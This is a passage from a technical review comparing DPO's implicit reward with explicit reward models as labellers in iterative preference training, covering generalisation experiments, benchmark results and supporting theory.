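Lin and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward loses the most accuracy when the new data differ greatly from the training data. Arena and Nectar both contain chat responses, and the implicit reward transfers well from one to the other. From HH-RLHF to Nectar, where both prompts and responses change, it trails the explicit reward model by 5.0 points. Summarisation fits this explanation less well, since it also differs greatly from HH-RLHF, but both labellers are so close to chance there that a lead of 1.3 points is weak evidence of which would be more useful.

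### Changing the prompts or the responses

A new dataset usually changes the prompts and the responses together. Lin and colleagues therefore ran two more controlled tests with Gemma 2B.

To test prompt shift, they trained both labellers on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The same group of people had judged both kinds of summary. To test response shift, they trained on UltraFeedback and kept its validation prompts, but replaced the responses with two new sets, one from Llama 3 8B Instruct and the other from RLHFlow's Llama 3 8B model after iterative DPO. GPT-4 judged the new pairs by the procedure used for UltraFeedback.

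The explicit reward model was more accurate under both prompt shift and response shift. Lin and colleagues plotted these results without printing the values, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its exact size. The prompt test also changes the responses to some extent, because summaries of news articles differ in content and style from summaries of Reddit posts.

The response test resembles iterative DPO in that some responses came from a model trained with it. But in iterative DPO, an implicit reward normally scores responses from its own policy, while here Gemma's implicit reward scored text from Llama. The experiment is therefore better evidence about unfamiliar responses in general than about whether a policy can judge its own responses.

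### Results from public benchmarks

Public benchmarks cover many more models, but usually without controlling their training data. In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 80 models on 2,985 pairs covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. They also used older test sets of human preferences, including conversations from Anthropic and summaries of Reddit posts. They scored DPO models by their implicit rewards and concluded that these rewards failed to generalise to the older sets.

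The difference looks large for some pairs of models. RM-Mistral-7B, an explicit reward model, scores within 4 points of Tulu 2 DPO 70B, a much larger DPO model, in all four main categories. But on the older human preference sets, the explicit reward model scores 75.3% and the DPO model scores 52.8%. The other three top-20 models with DPO in their names score between 49.5% and 55.7% on those sets, close to random guessing.

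Most of that gap probably reflects training data. An explicit reward model may have trained on other pairs from the same collections, which would make the test sets familiar to it. Lin and colleagues also used two of the collections. When they trained both kinds of Gemma 2B labeller on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward model led by only 1.2 points on HH-RLHF and 1.8 on Summarisation. A gap of about 20 points is too large to attribute to the difference between explicit and implicit rewards.

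Lin and colleagues also tested their Gemma 2B labellers on RewardBench's four main categories. The explicit reward model scored higher than the implicit reward after training on HH-RLHF (68.5% vs. 61.6%) and on UltraFeedback (69.4% vs. 63.8%). After training on Arena, the implicit reward scored higher (60.1% vs. 56.3%), largely because of its lead on reasoning (73.6% vs. 62.0%). Both Arena-trained labellers scored below 40% on safety and on difficult chat, so neither would be a good general labeller.

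Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) present a more direct challenge in *RM-Bench*. They found that DPO models did better than comparable explicit reward models. Their test differs from RewardBench in that GPT-4o wrote both responses in about four fifths of the pairs. Many of the wrong answers contain only subtle errors. In one example, a public reward model gave 4.48 to a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version with the same error.

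Liu and colleagues' test is closer to the labelling task in iterative DPO, where both responses also come from one model and may differ only in details. They also rewrote each response in several styles to see whether length and formatting could outweigh content. When the wrong answer had the more favoured style, even leading reward models averaged only 46.6% accuracy. This is reason to doubt that explicit reward models are always better at spotting small errors. It doesn't overturn the results of Lin and colleagues, who measured broader changes in data and kept the training pairs the same.

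Newer test responses make the task harder for explicit reward models too. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. The responses came from 20 models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In most categories the labeller has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the published table, averaged 84.1% but scored 66.3% on precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. The leading entries were explicit reward models and LLM judges, so the results are better evidence of how hard new responses are than of how implicit rewards compare.

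Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model family they were built from. This should matter less in iterative DPO than on a leaderboard, because both responses in a pair come from the same policy and any bonus for that policy's general style should mostly cancel.

### Accuracy on the policy's own responses

In iterative DPO, the labeller's accuracy matters most on responses sampled from the current policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this accuracy for explicit reward models, with Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the gold reward model, so they knew the true preference for every pair.

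Five reward models were trained on UltraFeedback prompts. They differed in the share of prompts paired with the policy's own responses, which ranged from none to all. The remaining prompts kept UltraFeedback's original responses. ArmoRM labelled every pair.

| Prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
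| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback responses does best on UltraFeedback and worst on responses from the policy it would have to label, where its accuracy is 17.5 points lower. Poor generalisation explains only part of this drop. A reward model trained entirely on the policy's responses recovered 7.3 points but still reached only 66.0%, probably because two samples from the same small model are often similar in quality.

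An even mix of the two kinds of response recovered 5.3 of those points and barely reduced accuracy on UltraFeedback. This gain is larger than the average difference between explicit and implicit rewards in Lin and colleagues' tests. But the mix requires trustworthy labels for the policy's responses. ArmoRM provided these for free in the experiment, while a developer would have to pay people or rely on a stronger model.

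Small differences in accuracy can grow when the loop chooses its pairs, because the highest- and lowest-scoring responses are easier to order than two random ones. Suppose the scores and the true quality of responses follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The accuracy on random pairs is then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 58.7% corresponds to $\rho = 0.27$, and 66.0% to $\rho = 0.48$. When each pair consists of the best and worst of 8 responses, these correlations give accuracies of about 71% and 85%. The difference doubles from 7 points to 14, and the share of wrong labels falls from 29% to 15%. By the same calculation, Lin and colleagues' accuracies of 65.6% and 62.0% for Gemma 2B trained on UltraFeedback become about 85% and 78%.

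These are illustrations, not measurements. A few badly overrated responses would make the accuracy lower than the normal distribution predicts. A developer can check the actual accuracy by asking people to judge a sample of the pairs the loop has chosen. A few hundred judgements would reveal a fall as large as 17 points but wouldn't reliably detect a 3-point difference between two labellers.

### Whether accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy

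Several studies have found that a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy, even though it should give better labels. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models produced the best language models.

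*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that, in experiments starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, more accurate reward models tended to produce better results, although reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different results. The relationship between accuracy and results was stronger for best-of-N sampling, where the reward model only picks the best of several responses, than for PPO.

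Malik and colleagues found the same contrast on a larger scale. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. They then trained the same policy by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The table shows six of these runs. Its last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they aren't comparable.

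| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, low-scoring model | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels deliberately reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
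| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but raising a reward model's score above about 50 brought hardly any further benefit, as long as the reward model matched the policy and the training prompts. The best reward model in the table, by both RewardBench 2 and best-of-16, barely improved the policy, and its base model had been post-trained differently from the policy. Reward models trained only on Skywork's data also did worse than expected from their scores, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the data's prompts being unlike those used in PPO.

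It isn't clear that iterative DPO has the same problem with mismatched base models. Dong and colleagues' policy improved even though its post-training differed from the reward model's. However, they didn't test a matched reward model, which might have done better.

### Why the gap between scores matters less for DPO

One explanation for the weak link between accuracy and results is that accuracy counts only the order of the scores. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO also depend on the size of the gaps between them. Razin and colleagues measure these gaps by the reward variance, which for a given prompt is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy:

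$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write, the gradient is close to zero and training is slow. Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to the variance of these scores to the power of −1/3, so it doubles when the variance falls by a factor of eight. It applies however accurate the reward model is.

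To test this, they compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate by construction, but its variance was only 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five trained reward models. Policy-gradient training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate models. Across all the reward models tested, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data. Combining variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94. Few reward models were tested, and one was built specifically to separate accuracy from variance, so the correlations illustrate the theory better than they predict results for ordinary reward models.

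With an imperfect reward model, the true reward stopped rising sooner and could fall, even when it rose quickly at first. This was especially likely when the reward model was accurate on UltraFeedback but inaccurate on the policy's own responses.

The result about variance doesn't carry over directly to iterative DPO with hard labels. The loop uses only the order of the scores, so the compressed version of ArmoRM would produce the same pairs as the original, and therefore the same policy. The labelling step is closer to best-of-N sampling than to PPO, because best-of-N also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling.

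The size of the gap between scores still matters if the developer uses predicted probabilities as labels or discards pairs with similar scores. It also matters when several responses are equally good. RewardBench 2 includes questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If all the sampled answers were right, ordinary iterative DPO would still mark one as chosen and another as rejected. Requiring a minimum score gap would remove such pairs if the reward model gives equally good answers similar scores.

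## Why implicit rewards misjudge unfamiliar wording

When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how well it would generalise to unfamiliar data compared with a separate reward model. Lin and colleagues later found that the implicit reward usually generalises worse, but they didn't establish why. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how each reward computes its score. They argue that an implicit reward depends too heavily on the exact tokens in a response, so it should do badly when a familiar kind of answer is worded in a new way.

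### Two scores from one network

A language model's backbone, which makes up most of the network, turns text into a list of numbers called the hidden representation, $h$. An output matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then turns $h$ into probabilities for the next token.

In an explicit reward model, the added linear layer is a single vector $u$, applied to the representation of the whole prompt and response:

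$$r_{\mathrm{EX}}(x,y) = \langle u,\, h_{x,y}\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so an explicit reward model should give a reworded answer a similar score. An implicit reward keeps the output matrix, so it also depends on the matrix row for each token in the response.

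### What one training step changes

Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. To keep the algebra manageable, they assumed that the backbone stays fixed and that training updates only $u$ or the output matrix. For the explicit reward model, the change is

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{EX}}(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

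Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The other response's wording affects its change in reward only through its representation, and it gains reward if that representation aligns better with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's.

For the implicit reward, the change is approximately

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{IM}}(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta\, g\,\beta^2\big[S(y_w) - S(y_l)\big], \qquad S(v) = \sum_{k}\sum_{j}\rho_{kj}(v)\,\big\langle \bar h_k,\, h_j(v)\big\rangle$$

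The sum $S(v)$ compares every token of the other response with every token of a training response $v$. The vector $\bar h_k$ represents the text before token $k$ of the other response, and $h_j(v)$ represents the text before token $j$ of $v$. The inner product again measures similarity, but the coefficient $\rho_{kj}$ can reverse its effect:

$$\rho_{kj}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_j] \;-\; q_j(\bar y_k) \;-\; p_k(v_j) \;+\; \sum_t p_k(t)\,q_j(t)$$

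The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The distributions $p_k$ and $q_j$ are the policy's next-token probabilities at the two positions. $\rho_{kj}$ is positive if the tokens match but can be negative if they differ, especially when each token would have been likely in the other's place, as is often true of synonyms.

Suppose the chosen answer is the single token "yes" and the rejected one is "no". The policy gives "yes" a probability of 50%, "certainly" 30% and "no" 10%, and spreads the rest thinly over other tokens. A small training step raises the score for "yes" by one unit and lowers the score for "no" by one unit. Because probabilities must still add up to one, this also lowers every token's log-probability by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 units. The net change in log-probability is +0.6 for "yes", −1.4 for "no" and −0.4 for every other token. "Certainly" therefore loses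 as much reward as "nope", although it means the same as the chosen answer. An explicit reward model would raise the score of "certainly" as long as it represented "certainly" and "yes" similarly.

For longer responses, the implicit reward may rank a paraphrase of the chosen response below a paraphrase of the rejected one, instead of tying them. The positions in longer responses have different contexts, so the negative terms can lower the reward of the first paraphrase more than that of the second.

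### The theorem about unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues proved this for a simplified case. The backbone is fixed, every training response is one token long, and both reward types can rank all the training pairs correctly. Training starts from the reference model and uses gradient descent with a small enough learning rate. The test responses are also single tokens, none of which appeared as a response in training.

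Under these conditions, both rewards eventually fit the training pairs perfectly. But on the test pairs, the implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate throughout training, however good the representations are. As in the example, training changes only the rows of the output matrix for tokens in the training pairs, so the relative probability of two unseen tokens stays the same as under the reference model. Their implicit rewards are therefore always equal, and a tie counts as half a success.

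The explicit reward model can do better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Training turns $u$ towards the direction that separates the chosen from the rejected representations with the widest margin. After enough training, the model correctly ranks every test pair that this direction ranks correctly. How many pairs that is depends on how well the backbone represents meaning.

Real responses share many tokens with the training data, and real training updates the backbone, so accuracy in practice is unlikely to be exactly 50%. The theorem also concerns new responses rather than new prompts. Razin and colleagues contrast it with a proof by Im and Li (2025) that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the responses stay the same.

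### Tests with reworded answers

The first experiment isolates the effect of wording. Razin and colleagues took prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, and wrote four chosen answers that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected answers that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both types of reward model on 80 prompts, this time updating the whole network, including the backbone. They then tested the models on new wordings, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

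Both rewards ranked the original answers perfectly. On the reworded answers, the explicit reward model stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit reward fell to 2.2% on the training prompts and 1.9% on new ones. These are averages over four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Other learning rates and values of $\beta$ gave similar results.

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, and the wording may have contributed. Two of the four rejected answers in training begin with "My", and none of the chosen answers do. Both of the reworded answers that express agreement also begin with "My". Training makes that opening less probable, which lowers the implicit reward of any response that starts with it. This is still the kind of token-level error the theory predicts, but other paraphrases might have given an accuracy closer to 50%.

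In the second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 ordinary preference pairs from UltraFeedback, once with each type of reward. They had GPT-4.1 reword the responses in the UltraFeedback test set with as little overlap as possible, and also translate them into French and Spanish. To test other domains, they used the mathematics and code pairs from RewardBench and the mathematics pairs from RewardMATH. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

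| Test set | Change from training | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | None | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | Wording | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback in French | Wording | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback in Spanish | Wording | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | Domain | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | Domain | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench code | Domain | 75.4 | 83.0 |

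The explicit reward model averages 66.5% under rewording and translation, compared with 60.2% for the implicit reward. It scored higher in all 18 comparisons on the paraphrased responses (six models with three training runs each). When the domain changes, the implicit reward scores higher, at 72.0% to 62.1%. About three quarters of that lead comes from RewardBench mathematics, where the explicit reward model performs close to chance. Each test set has only 200 pairs, so a difference of two or three points in one row means little.

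Paraphrasing lowers accuracy by about the same amount for both rewards, 6.5 points for the explicit reward model and 6.7 for the implicit reward. The implicit reward does worse on the paraphrases mainly because it was already 10.6 points behind on the familiar test set. Razin and colleagues explain that gap by arguing that even the familiar test responses express familiar kinds of content in new words. This is plausible, but it makes the experiment a less direct test of wording than the one with agreement and disagreement.

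The contrast was sharper after training on mathematics. With 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH, both rewards reached about 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs. On RewardBench mathematics, the explicit reward model scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%. Razin and colleagues class this shift between datasets as a change of wording because both contain mathematics, but they may differ in other ways too. On code, the implicit reward again did better, scoring 74.0% against 60.4% for the explicit reward model. On chat, both scored below 50% on every version of UltraFeedback, so neither was useful.

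The theory explains why the implicit reward does worse than the explicit one on reworded text, but not why it does better on code. Razin and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Whether an implicit reward must learn to generate

An older explanation is that an implicit reward comes from a model that also writes. Raising the reward of a response means raising its probability relative to the reference model. If writing a correct answer is harder than recognising one, an implicit reward seems harder to learn, because the model must learn to do both. Dong and colleagues had conjectured that judging generalises better than writing, and Lin and colleagues repeated this as a possible reason for their results.

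Razin and colleagues prove that a model's implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even if the model almost never generates a correct answer. For any task with correct and incorrect answers, suppose we multiply the reference probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The implicit reward of every correct answer is then exactly $\delta$ higher than that of every incorrect answer, so it ranks all such pairs correctly. But the probability of generating a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$. If the reference model generates a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new model generates one about once in 45 million.

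The proof shows only that such a model exists, so Razin and colleagues also tested whether training produces one. Their task used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large graph. They trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 graphs of ten points, each with one valid route and one invalid route. On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward was higher for the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. The model that supplied the implicit reward produced no valid routes when asked to write one for each training and test graph.

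This is good evidence against the claim that an implicit reward judges badly because it can't generate. But the task was artificial and every answer was plainly right or wrong, so the result doesn't rule out that generating interferes with judging in open-ended chat. The argument also concerns only the accuracy of labels. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between generating and checking to explain why training through a separate reward model produces better policies, and Razin and colleagues accept that this may be true.

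### Other possible causes

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) suggests another explanation, that an implicit reward may be harder to train. A small adjustment to an explicit reward model's linear layer can change a score a lot, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to get the same effect. In the paper's experiments on summaries of Reddit posts, the implicit reward had lower validation accuracy than the explicit one across three model sizes and four random seeds, with the data in the same order for both. Both rewards also used the same training settings apart from $\beta$, and those settings may have suited the explicit reward model better. Difficulty in training doesn't explain the results of Razin and colleagues, because both of their rewards ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly.

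Razin and colleagues tested two more differences with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. An explicit reward model normally uses only the representation of the finished response, so they trained one on the average representation over all its tokens. They also trained an implicit reward without a reference model. Neither change removed the pattern. Scoring responses with a model already trained by DPO still depends on its reference model. When Lambert and colleagues used a similar but incorrect one, the accuracy of DPO models fell to about the level of guessing.

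A third kind of reward model, which has no added linear layer, helps narrow down the cause. It receives the response followed by a question about whether the answer is correct, and its reward is the probability of "Yes". On UltraFeedback it scored 71.4% on familiar pairs, 66.6% under rewording and translation, and 61.6% under a change of domain, much like the ordinary explicit reward model. The linear layer is therefore not essential. The important similarity seems to be that neither model computes its score from the probabilities of the response's own tokens.

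### Why the accuracy tests disagree

Lin and colleagues found the explicit reward model more accurate under prompt shift, in a test where the task was always summarisation. Razin and colleagues found it less accurate than the implicit one when they moved from general chat to mathematics and code. The two results are compatible because only the second test changed the domain.

A more direct conflict remains, because both groups trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench's reasoning questions (mathematics and code) but got opposite results. The table gives their figures and the approximate number of training pairs. The 2,000-pair figures are Razin and colleagues' averages for mathematics and code, and the others are Lin and colleagues' results for Gemma 2B.

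| Training data | Pairs | Reasoning, explicit | Reasoning, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 2,000 | 63.4 | 78.4 |
| Arena | 22,000 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 83.0 | 71.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 115,000 | 70.3 | 65.0 |

The implicit reward is more accurate than the explicit reward model with the two smaller training sets and less accurate with the two larger ones. Most of the difference between the two UltraFeedback rows comes from the explicit reward model, which is about 20 points more accurate with the larger set. This may be because a new linear layer needs many varied pairs to learn a standard that carries over from chat to reasoning. But the datasets and language models also differ, and none of these experiments changed only the number of pairs.

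The amount of training data could also explain the results on familiar pairs. The implicit reward was 10.6 points behind with 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, but Lin and colleagues found an average difference of less than 2 points across their three models with about 100,000 pairs. This fits the theory, because a larger training set leaves fewer words and phrases unseen.

Tuning looks like a weaker explanation. Lin and colleagues tuned the learning rate and number of passes separately for each reward, as well as $\beta$ for the implicit one. In their published trials with Gemma 7B, these choices changed accuracy on familiar data by at most 1.4 points for the explicit reward model and 2.4 for the implicit reward. Razin and colleagues varied the learning rate and $\beta$ for their largest model and found the same pattern throughout. They didn't report varying the number of passes, however, and five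 passes over 2,000 pairs may affect the two rewards differently on new domains than one or two passes over 100,000.

Liu and colleagues found that DPO models performed better than comparable explicit reward models. This is somewhat consistent with the implicit reward's strength on reasoning, since mathematics and code are two of the four domains in their benchmark.

### Evidence from 2026

The closest recent test is *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark with four differently styled responses to each task. Each prompt specifies a style that only one response matches, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers. The explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 8B family chose the matching response in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for the family's DPO model. It scored higher in all four domains, including reasoning (59.2% to 54.1%).

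This supports the view that explicit reward models handle variations in style better, but it doesn't replicate the work of Razin and colleagues. Zhou and Li tested finished public models, so the training data may differ. They also reworded the prompts, while the theory concerns reworded responses. The result on reasoning doesn't contradict the implicit reward's wins in mathematics and code, because the benchmark's makers checked that the reasoning responses were correct and the models had to judge only their style. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) repeats the conclusion that implicit rewards fit their training data but often generalise poorly. It presents this as background to a new method and doesn't test it.

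### Shifts that iterative DPO is likely to produce

Each round of iterative DPO changes how the policy writes, so the labeller will almost certainly have to score unfamiliar wording. The paraphrasing test is the closest to this situation, and the explicit reward model led by 10.8 points on it after training on 2,000 pairs. For a large preference dataset, Lin and colleagues' average lead of about 3 points on unfamiliar data is a more realistic guide.

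The formula for $\rho_{kj}$ is a further reason for caution when a policy labels its own responses. The negative terms are largest for tokens to which the policy assigns high probability, and its own samples consist mostly of such tokens. But two responses from one policy share much of their wording, which should cancel some of the error. Neither Razin and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues measured how accurately an implicit reward ranks its own policy's samples, so the size of this effect is unknown.

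The domain changes if the developer chooses prompts unlike the preference data, for example by adding mathematics or code in later rounds when the data are mostly chat. An explicit reward model trained on a few thousand chat pairs would be a risky labeller for those prompts, and the implicit reward might do better. With around 100,000 varied pairs, the evidence from Gemma 2B favours the explicit reward model again.

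A developer can test for sensitivity to wording before the first round by having a language model paraphrase both responses in a few hundred labelled pairs, keeping the labels, and measuring each labeller's accuracy on the paraphrased pairs. When Razin and colleagues checked 40 of their paraphrases by hand, 39 had kept the original meaning. Accuracy on the paraphrased pairs is more informative than the drop from the originals, because on UltraFeedback both rewards lost about the same amount of accuracy, but one was still much more accurate.

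## What theory says about fresh pairs and labelling errors

Suppose a developer trains an explicit reward model on the same pairs that offline DPO would use, then uses it to label new responses from the policy. This looks redundant, because neither a second model nor more samples can add to the original human judgements. According to the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, processing a dataset can't increase the information it carries about its source.

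Swamy and colleagues prove that fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it gives the same policy as DPO, however few pairs there are. They assume that reward models and policies can express exactly the same rewards, and that training always finds the best solution.

Their experiments gave a different result. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, starting the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint and training both on the same pairs. They then ran a round of iterative DPO with 25 responses per prompt. With the same loss, settings and number of training steps, this beat offline DPO by 10 to 12 points of win rate, and the gap stayed about the same when they used only a fraction of the preference data.

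The two results are compatible because the inequality limits what an ideal learner could extract from the pairs but doesn't guarantee that DPO extracts it. How using a reward model gets more out of the same data is still an open question.

### Fresh pairs cover what the policy now writes

One explanation is coverage, since a fixed dataset provides little information about the responses a trained policy produces. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that offline DPO would need an infinite dataset covering every prompt and response to guarantee that it reaches the best policy.

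Their analysis treats the reward as a weighted sum of $d$ features of the response, $\phi(x,y)$, and measures how uncertain the data leave a new comparison:

$$u(y_1,y_2) = \big\|\phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how the responses in earlier pairs differed. The uncertainty $u$ is large when two new responses differ in a way that earlier pairs rarely did. If no earlier pair differed in whether the response included a worked example, we can't tell from the data how much people value one. Each informative comparison reduces the uncertainty, and the number of very uncertain comparisons a learner can encounter grows no faster than roughly in proportion to $d$. A learner that keeps comparing its best policy with uncertain alternatives therefore eventually runs out of very uncertain comparisons.

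Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show that sampling from the current policy is enough, without seeking out uncertain alternatives, because each update improves the next batch of pairs. They define coverage, where lower is better, as the smallest number $C$ for which the target policy's features never vary more than $C$ times as much as the sampling policy's.

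Suppose the target policy includes a worked example in half of its answers, and the starting policy includes one in 1 of every 1,000. The variance of a yes-or-no feature with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, so $C$ is about 0.25/0.001, or 250. If one round of training raises the starting policy's share to 10%, $C$ falls to 2.8, and the next batch contains many more useful comparisons.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the distance from the target policy that the developer will accept, and $R$ a limit on the initial distance. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of labelled pairs needed is

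$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

Here $C$ is the worst coverage within distance $R$ of the target. With $C = 250$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give 25,000 pairs offline and 2,500 on-policy.

Both analyses assume fresh labels that follow people's true preferences. Xiong and colleagues model the earlier projects at Anthropic and Meta, in which people compared responses from updated models about once a week. Kim and colleagues assume an exact source of preferences, and note that if the source is inexact, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences instead.

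The offline lower bound applies to every method that learns from the original pairs, including one that first fits a reward model to them. A loop that labels new pairs with a fixed reward model of this kind is therefore still offline with respect to human preferences. Coverage explains why the policy quickly learns to produce what the reward model scores highly, but not why the reward model's rankings should be better than those DPO learns directly from the original pairs.

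One of Swamy and colleagues' experiments fits this account. They built a dataset entirely from the starting policy's responses, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Training on new samples from the starting policy, labelled by the reward model, only matched offline DPO. But training on samples from the policy after offline DPO, whose responses weren't in the dataset, improved that policy further.

Other results suggest that coverage is only part of the explanation. When Swamy and colleagues added new prompts and nearly tripled the number of fresh pairs, the win rate barely changed. They also cite earlier work in which a KL penalty, computed on the policy's own samples, narrowed but did not close the gap between offline and online training.

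### A single score is easier to estimate

Another possibility is that the reward model simply learns human preferences better from the same pairs. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, support this with a bound on estimation error. Suppose the learner picks the most likely candidate $\hat p$ from a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ of preference functions that includes the true one, $p^*$. After $n$ pairs, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

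$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_H^2(\hat p,\,p^*)\big] \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}$$

The squared Hellinger distance $D_H^2$ measures how far the estimated preference probabilities are from the true ones. With 10,000 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.0034 for a class of a million candidates and 0.0061 for a class of a trillion. The bound is looser for the larger class because the learner has more ways to fit the data by accident.

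Zhang and colleagues argue that the implicit reward belongs to a larger class of functions than the explicit reward. In Pythia 1.4B, the output layer of an explicit reward model has about 2,000 parameters, while the layer that produces token probabilities has about 103 million.

The bound supports only a modest conclusion. Neural networks don't form a finite class, and Zhang and colleagues say that the theorem mainly shows how error grows with the size of the class. They also limit the comparison to models of the same scale, so a developer can't use it to decide whether a small reward model should label for a large policy. A looser upper bound also doesn't prove that the error is larger. The theorem bounds the expected error on pairs like those in the training data, so it doesn't cover the unfamiliar responses of later rounds.

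Zhang and colleagues took pairs from HH-RLHF, assigned the training labels at random, and trained DPO and an explicit reward model from the same Pythia 1.4B checkpoint for three passes. Because the labels were random, a model could lower its training loss only by memorising them. DPO's training loss fell close to zero, while the explicit reward model's stayed near the level of random guessing. On validation pairs with the original labels, DPO's loss rose and the explicit reward model's stayed the same.

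This shows that the two models differ in how readily they memorise noise, but it may overstate how much they differ in capacity. Zhang and colleagues trained both at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. In their other controlled experiments, they use that rate for explicit reward models but a tenth of it for DPO. The explicit reward model also has a backbone of more than a billion parameters, so it might memorise the labels with more passes over the data.

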